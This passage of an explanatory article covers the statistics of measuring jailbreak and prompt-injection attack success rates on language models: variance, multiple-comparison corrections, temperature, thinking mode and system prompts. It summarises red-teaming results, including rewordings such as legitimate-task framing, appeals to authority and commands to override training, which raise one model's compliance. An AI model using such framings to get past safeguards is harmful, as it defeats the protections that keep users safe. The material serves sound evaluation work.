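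The conclusion also depends on which prompts the claim covers. If it covers only these 61, the only uncertainty comes from randomness between runs, and the *z* of 2.0 is, if anything, too low. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals from pooled runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

### More runs or more prompts

If each of *n* requests gets *m* runs, the variance of the average ASR is

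$$\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{ASR}}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right).$$

The between-request variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the success probability varies across requests. The within-request variance $\sigma_w^2$ measures the randomness between runs of the same request, and is the average of $p(1-p)$, where *p* is a request's own success probability. More runs per request reduce only the within-request contribution to the uncertainty, while more requests reduce both contributions.

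In Miller's example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Zhou and colleagues found that repeated runs helped much less in practice. They ran 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so there was little randomness to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

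*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Using results from many models and tests, Wang found that averaging several runs can greatly reduce the uncertainty of a comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically had to reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4.

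The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues studied a single model's score, where most of the variance came from differences in difficulty between problems. Wang studied paired differences, where much of that variation cancels and most of what remains is randomness between runs. Temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, while Wang found that randomness between runs usually dominated at 0.7 to 1. On one test, it dominated at 0.8 but not at 0.2.

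More runs are therefore most useful when testers pair the results and outcomes vary from run to run. Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, so the gain for ASRs could differ. If a model almost always refuses some requests and almost always answers others, extra runs will add little.

Cost also affects the choice. When the aim is to estimate one model's ASR as precisely as possible on a fixed budget, the best number of runs per request is

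$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a new request}}{\text{cost of one run}}}.$$

With the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of a run. Ten runs per prompt, as in the Claude Code test, would be the best choice only if a new prompt took about 350 times the resources of a run. Still, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because one run per problem is not enough to separate the two kinds of variance.

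### Many comparisons at once

A tester who compares two models on six attacks in seven languages makes 42 comparisons. If the models are equally safe throughout and the comparisons are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

Comparisons that share data are not independent, which changes the chance of finding at least one false difference but doesn't eliminate it. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one false difference appeared in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% for independent tests.

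The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It lowered the false alarm rate in the simulation to 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

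Both methods limit the chance of making even one false claim. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false claims among the differences a tester reports, usually to 5%. It suits a broad search for weak spots better, because a few false leads do little harm there. A claim that a model is worse in a particular language needs the stricter guarantee.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a ranking. Mandujano Reyes found five significant differences among six real models, but only three remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction. Correction also increases the amount of data needed. With 42 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.12%, and each comparison needs about twice as many requests to reach the same power as it would without correction.

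The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the published table. Testers can limit the number of comparisons by choosing the main ones in advance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes tests on safety benchmarks, corrects across a stated group of primary tests and labels the others exploratory.

### Hierarchical models as an alternative

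A hierarchical model analyzes all the responses together instead of comparing models pair by pair. A simple version for attack success is

$$\log\frac{p_{iM}}{1-p_{iM}} = \mu + \alpha_M + u_i,$$

where $p_{iM}$ is the probability that request *i* succeeds against model *M*. The term $\alpha_M$ describes how vulnerable the model is, and $u_i$ describes how hard the request is to refuse. Because both models' results on a request share the same $u_i$, the analysis accounts for pairing and repeated runs. Further terms can represent languages, attacks or templates.

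*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework of this kind, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Such models use partial pooling, which pulls an estimate based on little data toward the average of similar groups. This makes extreme results in small groups less likely to cause false alarms, but it can also hide a real problem. If refusals fail badly in one language and the tester has only 20 requests in that language, pooling will make it look more like the others.

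Supporters think the field should use these methods more. The talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* accepts that Miller's formulas are statistically correct but calls the approach "very myopic", since generalized linear models already solve nearly all variations of the problem. NIST found that hierarchical models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap on an agent test, and finds that the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data available.

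They are also easier to get wrong. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model with a term for each subject but none for each question, which lost nearly all the benefit of pairing. In an early simulation, the software missed the clustering, estimating it as zero. For comparing two models on one list, paired differences with cluster-robust standard errors are simpler and easier for outsiders to check.

### A complete analysis plan

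*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) combines most of these methods. The study compares different phrasings of 250 medical questions on one small open model. The questions cover five kinds of answer that the model should not give. Each question has an original version and five reworded ones, and Buskila sent each version three times, for a total of 4,500 responses.

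Buskila calculates the ASR for each phrasing, then how much each rewording raises the ASR above that of the unaltered questions. The intervals for these increases come from a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole questions.

For the significance tests, Buskila takes the majority vote of the three runs for each question and phrasing, and pairs the votes by question. Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions, shows that the six phrasings do not all have the same rate. McNemar tests then compare each of the five rewordings with the unaltered version, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Buskila also fits a logistic regression to all the responses, with standard errors clustered by question.

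| Kind of rewording | Change in ASR (points) | McNemar p-value, corrected | Regression p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as a legitimate task | +24.0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Appeal to authority | +14.7 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Repetition | +8.3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Command to override training | +3.6 | 0.19 | 0.011 |
| Demand for an answer | +3.1 | 0.10 | 0.034 |

The legitimate-task framing had the largest effect, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. The framing turned 69 questions from failures into successes and two from successes into failures, and the bootstrap interval for the change runs from 19.1 to 28.9 points.

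The two smallest effects are significant in the regression but not in the McNemar tests. A likely reason is the majority vote, which hides a change from zero to one success in three runs. The correction for multiple tests does not explain the disagreement, since the McNemar p-values would have been about 0.19 and 0.08 without it, and both regression results would remain significant under the same correction. The regression suggests that these two rewordings have a small effect, although Buskila calls them essentially inert.

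The intervals still leave out some of the uncertainty. The Wilson intervals around the six separate rates treat all 750 responses to a phrasing as independent, which gives a margin of about 3 points for the unaltered questions. Counting each question once would give nearly 6. The bootstrap avoids this mistake, but it treats the 250 questions as unrelated, even though Buskila generated them from 25 sentence templates. Resampling whole templates would better show how the results might change with differently worded questions.

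## How do temperature and other decoding settings change the rate?

A confidence interval for an ASR applies only to the settings the tester used. In most published experiments, changing the temperature within the range up to about 1 has less effect on how many requests succeed than on which ones do. Some newer models don't follow this pattern, especially at higher temperatures.

### What each setting does

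Before generating each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model gives every possible token *v* a score $z_v$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

At a temperature of zero, the software simply takes the token with the highest score, which researchers call greedy decoding.

Suppose a response can open in only two ways, and at a temperature of 1 the model refuses 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time. The odds are 19 to 1 in favor of refusing. A temperature of *T* raises these odds to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 361 to 1, so the model complies 0.3% of the time. At a temperature of 2, they fall to about 4.4 to 1, and it complies 19% of the time.

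Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the software draws one. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. That group may be a single token when one token has most of the probability, or hundreds when the probability is spread widely. The seed is the starting number for the random number generator. No seed is safer than another, so differences between seeds are chance variation.

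The same temperature can have very different effects depending on the other settings. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) first ran Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p of 0.9. At a temperature of 2.0, their software flagged 99.97% of its responses as garbled, so they switched to another method of removing unlikely tokens. The study's Qwen and Gemma models stayed mostly coherent at that temperature under their own defaults, which include a top-k limit of 20 or 64.

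### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Repeated runs of greedy decoding can give different text, even though it involves no random draw. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Graphics processors may change that order, for example when they handle a different number of requests at once. The difference changes which token is chosen only when the top two tokens have almost the same score, but a single different token can change everything that follows.

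Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they set top-k to 1, which should be equivalent to greedy decoding. Two responses to the same request matched for a sentence and a half and then diverged. They suspect this happened because they used a low-precision number format and split the model across several processors.

Responses to the same request at a temperature of zero vary more for some models than for others. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran each request five times at this setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of requests, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the differences in wording didn't change whether the model refused.

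### How often individual requests change outcome

Larsen's main experiment used 876 unaltered requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A judge model then labeled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. The table also shows how often the label changed among the five seeds at each temperature.

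| Model | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Unstable requests, those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, were concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A test list with many copyright requests will therefore make a model look more erratic.

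Larsen also calculated how many responses a tester needs to label a request correctly, taking the majority label across all five seeds as correct. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label for 98.7% of requests at a temperature of zero and 90.3% at 1.0. With three responses, agreement was 97.4% at 0.3 and 94.8% at 1.0. Larsen recommends one response per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten if the tester pools results from several temperatures.

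These agreement figures are somewhat optimistic because the responses being checked also count toward the majority. When all five are used, agreement is necessarily 100%. The advice is meant for classifying individual requests. One response per request gives an unbiased estimate of the average single-attempt ASR at any temperature. A majority vote would estimate a different quantity, since a request that succeeds 40% of the time would usually count as a failed attack.

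Some of the instability comes from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge labeled those responses inconsistently for nine of the requests. The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at a temperature of zero. Larsen ran the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

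A second judge agreed with the first on 89.1% of responses from two of the models. Because most responses were refusals, two judges labeling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of requests whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that drop may come from removing answers that really were borderline, not just from removing judge errors.

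### Why the average can stay flat

The models in Larsen's study became less consistent as the temperature rose, but they did not become more compliant overall. The rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, where it was 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some responses at this temperature may have been too incoherent to count as compliance.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the jailbreak experiment by Huang and colleagues with far more responses per request. They used 100 requests and the same 49 combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p, collected 49 responses per request under each combination, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

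For Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. With 4,900 responses per combination, randomness between runs would move each rate by less than a percentage point, so the flat trend is reliable for these 100 requests. This partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that certain decoding settings make models more vulnerable. The ASR for Llama 2 7B Chat rose more clearly with temperature, so even closely related models can differ.

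The success probabilities of individual requests changed much more than the average did. At low temperatures, most were close to 0 or 1. At higher temperatures, many fell, while others rose slightly from almost zero. These changes matter a lot when an attacker can try repeatedly, because a small chance of success adds up over many attempts.

In the two-option example, these changes can nearly cancel out. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases one request's chance of success from 5% to 19% and lowers another's from 80% to 67%. The average barely moves, from 42.5% to 42.7%, although the outcomes of both requests become less predictable.

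A flat average also has a simple consequence for the margin of error. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the between-request and within-request variances always satisfy

$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 = \bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p}),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average success probability. If temperature leaves the average at 20%, the total stays at 0.16, and a test with one response per request is equally precise at every temperature. What changes is how the total divides. At high temperatures, more of it comes from randomness between runs, which is the part that repeated runs reduce.

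Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, also found that the average ASR hardly changed with temperature for any model or type of prompt. They tested 460 harmful prompts on four models at six temperatures from 0 to 1, in standard English, in a mixture of Hindi and English, and in that mixture with phonetic misspellings.

Without a jailbreak template, the standard deviation across prompts averaged 0.370, compared with 0.136 across temperatures. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that a prompt's content matters more than the temperature. However, they drew only one response at each temperature, so the 0.136 includes chance variation as well as any effect of temperature.

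Temperature can affect a particular model's failure rate even when the average is flat. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled one model 100 times per prompt and found that the failure rate rose slightly with temperature, from 5.5% at 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Howard and colleagues tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three from the Gemma 4 family. They compared each model's greedy response to every prompt with ten sampled responses at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At a temperature of 2.0, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding.

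On its own, this figure would exaggerate the effect of temperature. It covers only prompts the model initially refused, so any change has to be toward compliance. Refusal rates on all harmful prompts are more informative because they also count cases where the model switched from compliance to refusal. The table gives these rates for 1,000 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. The last two columns cover all the prompts from three datasets that the model refused under greedy decoding, including some harmless ones. They show how often at least one of ten sampled responses was a coherent non-refusal.

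| Model | Refusals, greedy | Refusals, *T* = 2.0 | Any non-refusal in ten, *T* = 1.0 | Any non-refusal in ten, *T* = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.9% | 75.7% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 71.9% | 3.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 73.2% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
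| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% | 78.7% | 14.2% | 28.4% |

Even at this extreme temperature, the average refusal rate fell by less than 3 points for five of the seven models. It fell by 6.4 points for Gemma-4-E4B and 9.6 for Qwen3.8-27B. Responses to individual prompts became less stable in every model.

The ranking changed too. Qwen3.8 refused slightly more than Qwen3.5 under greedy decoding but about 5 points less at a temperature of 2.0. Garbled text may explain much of this reversal, since it counted as a failure to refuse and made up as much as 7% of Qwen3.8's sampled responses on WildJailbreak.

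Models that refuse nearly everything may be especially likely to break the pattern. Most attacks on them have a success probability close to zero, so randomness can raise many of these probabilities but can lower few of them by much. The three models with the highest refusal rates under greedy decoding had the three largest drops, although seven models are too few to confirm this explanation.

Raising the temperature within the ordinary range can also make models with extra safety training more vulnerable. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests a safety training method on reasoning models based on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. The trained models' ASR generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, and ASR on WildJailbreak rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8.

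Part of a measured rise in ASR can come from how the tester recognizes refusals. Howard and colleagues examined harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding. The share of sampled responses with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at a temperature of 1.0 to 47.3% at 2.0, but coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the other responses still refused, but in less familiar words. A judge that searches for standard phrases would therefore greatly overstate the increase in ASR.

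For the newest commercial models, the available evidence comes from repeated runs of agent tasks. *BARC-Bench* (2026) reports both the tasks on which at least one of five attempts avoids a safety violation and the tasks on which all five do. GPT-6 Astra did best on the stricter measure across 110 tasks, but the results show that a model that is safe on one attempt may not be safe on all five. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with tools, repeated runs exposed more failures in every model. Newer models are therefore still inconsistent, but repeated runs alone can't show how much of this depends on temperature.

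### Reasoning mode as a setting

Many recent models can generate reasoning before they answer, a mode that Anthropic calls thinking. Howard and colleagues turned this mode off for the newer models they tested. Using it can raise or lower ASR, sometimes by a large amount.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the two modes in tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads during a task. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in browser use. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. All figures are from tests without additional safeguards.

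| Task | Model | With thinking | Without thinking | Scenarios, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 23 / 38 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% | 13 / 8 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% | 7 / 9 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% | 1 / 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% | 81 / 60 of 129 |
| Browser use | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% | 11 / 15 of 129 |

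Thinking made Opus 4.8 less vulnerable in coding and more vulnerable in browser use. Both differences look real even if each scenario counts only once. With thinking, the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded was 37.5 percentage points lower in coding (unpaired 95% interval about 21 to 54) and 16 points higher in browser use (about 4 to 28). The computer-use results with and without thinking are too close to interpret, and the direction of the difference depends on which of the two ways of counting is used.

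The coding attacks came from a tool that had practiced on earlier models, while professional testers wrote the browser attacks, so the reversal doesn't show that browsing itself makes thinking harmful. The effect also seems specific to the model, since for Opus 5 the differences between modes are small enough to be due to chance in all three tests.

Comparing models tested in different modes can produce a misleading ranking. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 only with thinking, and its browser ASR was 29.7%. This is close to Opus 4.8's 31.5% in the same mode. Comparing it with Opus 4.8's 17.8% without thinking would make Opus 4.8 look much safer.

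Averaging results from thinking and non-thinking modes can hide the difference between them. Opus 4.8's average in coding would be about 12%, which doesn't represent either mode. On the 112 malicious computer-use tasks, Anthropic averages both modes for Opus and Sonnet models but uses only thinking mode for Mythos models, so the refusal rates of 93.75% for Opus 5 and 85.71% for Mythos 5 come from different settings.

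### Choosing settings for a comparison

The simplest design runs every model once per request under a single fixed setting, often greedy decoding. This works well for checking whether an update has made a model worse, because the results have little random variation. However, they apply only to that setting, and greedy decoding can hide weaknesses that users would meet in practice. In the two-option example, it turns a 5% chance of compliance into zero.

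A crossed sweep tests every model on the same requests under every combination of settings, with several seeds for each. This is the design to use for claims that a ranking holds across settings or that temperature affects one model more than another. Testers need at least two responses per request in each combination to separate the effect of a setting from chance. The dataset grows quickly, as Larsen's 70,080 responses show. Reporting each setting separately is better than averaging over the whole sweep, because the average describes conditions that no user encounters.

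The third option is to run each model with its developer's default settings. This supports claims about how the products behave for ordinary users. It can't show which model has the better refusal training, since a difference in attack success rate may come from the defaults. For example, Qwen2.5 ships with a top-p of 0.8 and Qwen3.8 with 0.95.

Default settings matter less when the attacker can change them, as anyone running an open-weight model can. The relevant measure is then the ASR under the setting that most favors the attacker. A tester can look for that setting by trying many, but should measure its ASR on new requests, because the highest of many observed rates is usually high partly by luck.

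## Can a system prompt reverse the ranking of two models?

The ranking of two models reverses in Anthropic's harmful-request test, reported in the Claude Opus 5 system card. Claude Opus 4.8 does better than Claude Sonnet 5 when neither has a system prompt, but Sonnet 5 does better on claude.ai, where both run with Anthropic's system prompt.

### What surrounds the user's message

A chat model receives the system prompt and the conversation as a single text. A chat template joins them and marks where each message starts and who sent it. Refusal training uses a particular template, so a tester who uses another one is testing the model outside its training conditions. Some templates also add text. For example, Qwen2.5's template inserts a short default system prompt if the tester doesn't supply one. An agent's system prompt also describes its tools and the rules for using them.

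"No system prompt" is therefore one setting among many, and few finished products use it. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) reports that even the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant" slightly changed the refusal rates it measured.

Some studies give each model a different system prompt. In *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025), Vicuna's prompt asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers, while Llama 2's also forbids harmful, unethical or dangerous content. A gap between the two models' ASRs would partly reflect the difference in prompts.

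### The reversal in numbers

Anthropic reports these harmless response rates (100% minus the ASR) in the Opus 5 card.

| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% (± 0.13) | 98.79% (± 0.09) | +1.33 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 98.51% (± 0.14) | +1.57 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | +2.55 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | +2.20 |

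Sonnet 5 moves from 0.81 points behind Opus 4.8 to 0.41 points ahead. Opus 5 stays behind Opus 4.8, but the gap shrinks from 1.12 points to 0.25.

Statisticians call this an interaction between model and setting, meaning that the effect of the setting depends on the model. Its size is the difference of the two differences. If $h_{M0}$ is model *M*'s harmless response rate without a system prompt and $h_{M1}$ is its rate on claude.ai, then

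$$\Delta = (h_{A1}-h_{A0})-(h_{B1}-h_{B0}).$$

The standard error of Δ combines those of the four rates, as in the comparison of Qwen and Llama. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, Δ is 2.55 − 1.33 = 1.22 points. Its uncertainty depends on what the ± values mean. The captions don't define them, so they could be 95% margins or single standard errors.

| Quantity | Points | 95% interval if ± is a 95% margin | 95% interval if ± is a standard error |
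|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5, no system prompt | 0.81 | 0.61 to 1.01 | 0.42 to 1.20 |
| Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 4.8, claude.ai | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Interaction, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 0.77 to 1.67 |
| Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5, no system prompt | 1.12 | 0.91 to 1.33 | 0.72 to 1.52 |
| Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5, claude.ai | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | −0.08 to 0.58 |
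| Interaction, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | 0.87 | 0.61 to 1.13 | 0.35 to 1.39 |

A significant interaction between model and system prompt does not establish a reversal, because the gap between the two models could have shrunk without changing direction. The evidence shows a reversal only if one model leads significantly with the system prompt and the other leads significantly without it. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 meet this condition whether or not the ± values are 95% margins, but Opus 4.8's 0.25-point lead over Opus 5 is significant only if they are.

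The card's ± values are almost certainly 95% margins rather than standard errors. In its test on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 has a rate of 99.95% ± 0.09 on claude.ai, which is a failure rate of 0.05%. The standard error of a failure rate is at most about as large as the rate itself, since both are about 1/*n* with one failure in *n* responses, and the standard error is smaller relative to the rate with more failures. So 0.09 is too big to be the standard error here, but a 95% margin can be up to 1.96 times the rate, or about 0.10.

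However, the published margins are probably too narrow for claims about new requests. Opus 4.8's margin without a system prompt is what about 56,000 independent responses would give, and Fable 5's is what about 26,000 would give. Anthropic tested Fable 5 only with thinking on, but it averages results with thinking on and off for Opus 4.8. It therefore seems to count the two modes as independent data. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it translated benign requests into several languages and ran them in both modes. If the harmful requests work the same way, each one produces 14 related responses, from seven languages and two modes.

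In the worst case, all 14 have the same outcome, and the margins should be 3.7 times as wide. Sonnet 5's lead on claude.ai would then be 0.41 ± 0.43 points, which is not quite significant, but the interaction would still be significant at 1.22 ± 0.86. The true margins are probably narrower, and pairing the models' results by request could narrow them further.

The Sonnet 5 system card reports a reversal that holds even in this worst case. Without a system prompt, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a harmless response rate of 97.71%, against 96.65% for Sonnet 5. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 is ahead, with 99.20% against 98.29%. With the wider margins, Sonnet 4.6 leads by 1.06 ± 0.74 points without a system prompt, and Sonnet 5 leads by 0.91 ± 0.49 points on claude.ai.

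Thinking mode cannot explain either reversal, because Anthropic averages results with and without thinking in both columns for all three models. It complicates the result for Opus 5, whose score without a system prompt averages both modes but whose claude.ai score covers only thinking mode. In Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, thinking raised the harmless response rate of Claude Opus 4.1 from 98.45% to 99.06%. If thinking helped Opus 5 as much, the change of mode would account for about 0.3 points of its 2.20-point gain.

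The gap between the two Opus models would also have shrunk if both had responded equally well to their prompts in relative terms, which explains part of the narrowing. Opus 4.8's ASR fell by 52% on claude.ai, and the same proportional fall for Opus 5 would have narrowed the gap to about 0.53 points. A reversal doesn't have this ambiguity, because the order changes whether we compare rates, ratios or odds.

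### Why one model gains more than another

Anthropic tests each new model on claude.ai with a near-final version of that model's production prompt, so the claude.ai column may compare models with different prompts. It also revises the prompt to fix weaknesses it finds in testing. For example, before releasing Opus 4.8, it added instructions to keep responses concise where appropriate and not to speculate about a user's mental state. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic says that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with that model's problems in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model can therefore improve a lot with its production prompt if written instructions easily correct its failures. Many of Sonnet 5's failures were of this kind, such as giving specific drug doses as harm-reduction advice.

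Claude Fable 5.1 is the most extreme case. Anthropic reports in the model's card that it had the lowest harmless response rate of five models without a system prompt, but nearly matched the best rate on claude.ai. Thinking was on in both tests.

In the same card, Fable 5's claude.ai rate is 99.54%, up from 98.51% in the Opus 5 card two months earlier. That increase moved it from the lowest claude.ai rate in the earlier card to the highest in the later one. Its rate without a system prompt stayed at 96.94%. A revised system prompt is a more likely cause than the routine evaluation updates Anthropic cites for such changes, because new test prompts or a new judge would probably have changed both rates.

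Adding the product's system prompt can also make a model less safe. In longer conversations about child safety, Sonnet 4.6's rate of appropriate responses fell from 92% without a system prompt to 85% on claude.ai, while Sonnet 5's rose from 88% to 96%. Anthropic observed that the claude.ai prompt was sometimes more permissive toward fictional and creative framings. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports a similar fall for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 93% to 87%, in conversations about elections.

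### Experiments that change only the system prompt

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is the classic example. Its original default system prompt stressed safety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares the 7-billion-parameter chat version with that prompt, with a rewritten prompt that stresses only helpfulness, and with no prompt. The ASRs were 51%, 82% and 92% respectively with GPT-4 as the judge, and 74%, 93% and 95% with Llama Guard. The safety prompt also made the model refuse harmless questions that looked unsafe, and Meta later dropped it as the default.

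A safety prompt may help a model recognize harmful requests, or it may just make the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested this on 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each priority had vague, explicit and very explicit versions, with three wordings of each. They sent the same requests with each system prompt and with no system prompt.

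Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to give a particular answer. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, *F* the share of safe requests it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

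A higher *d′* means that refusals distinguish better between unsafe and safe requests. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily.

The system prompts mostly changed *c*, which averaged 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing. All 13 models moved in the same direction. At a typical *d′* of 2.37, that shift raises refusals from about 74% to 81% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones. More explicit prompts also made models refuse more, but didn't significantly improve *d′*.

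Attack success rates differed much more between models than between system prompts. This suggests that a system prompt is unlikely to reverse the ranking of two models with very different rates, but could easily do so when the rates are similar.

The evidence is best for the ten open-weight models, which were tested on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, and a human rater agreed with the final automated labels on only 69% of 105 responses from these three models. The matched comparison of all 13 models uses eight unsafe requests, so a single response changes a model's refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points.

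Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the prompt covers. *OffTopicEval* (2025), which tests whether assistants built for one subject refuse questions about other subjects, lengthened its prompt one paragraph at a time. Qwen-3 30B's refusals of disguised off-topic questions rose from 2.5% to 23.5%, while models' accuracy on permitted questions barely changed. Some models improved less, and very long prompts sometimes reduced refusals.

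*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse stored memories about a user, found no systematic difference between general-purpose prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But it compared them on only 50 samples, so it could have missed differences of 10 points or more.

### Is the reversed ranking a safety gain?

Combining the harmful-request test with the matching test on benign requests gives the same two measures for Anthropic's results. The figures below come from the Sonnet 5 card and are approximate, because a harmless response isn't always a refusal and the method assumes that the distributions follow bell curves even far out in the tails.

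| Model | Setting | Harmless response rate | Benign requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | No system prompt | 97.46% | 0.35% | 4.65 | 0.37 |
| Opus 4.8 | claude.ai | 98.79% | 0.55% | 4.80 | 0.14 |
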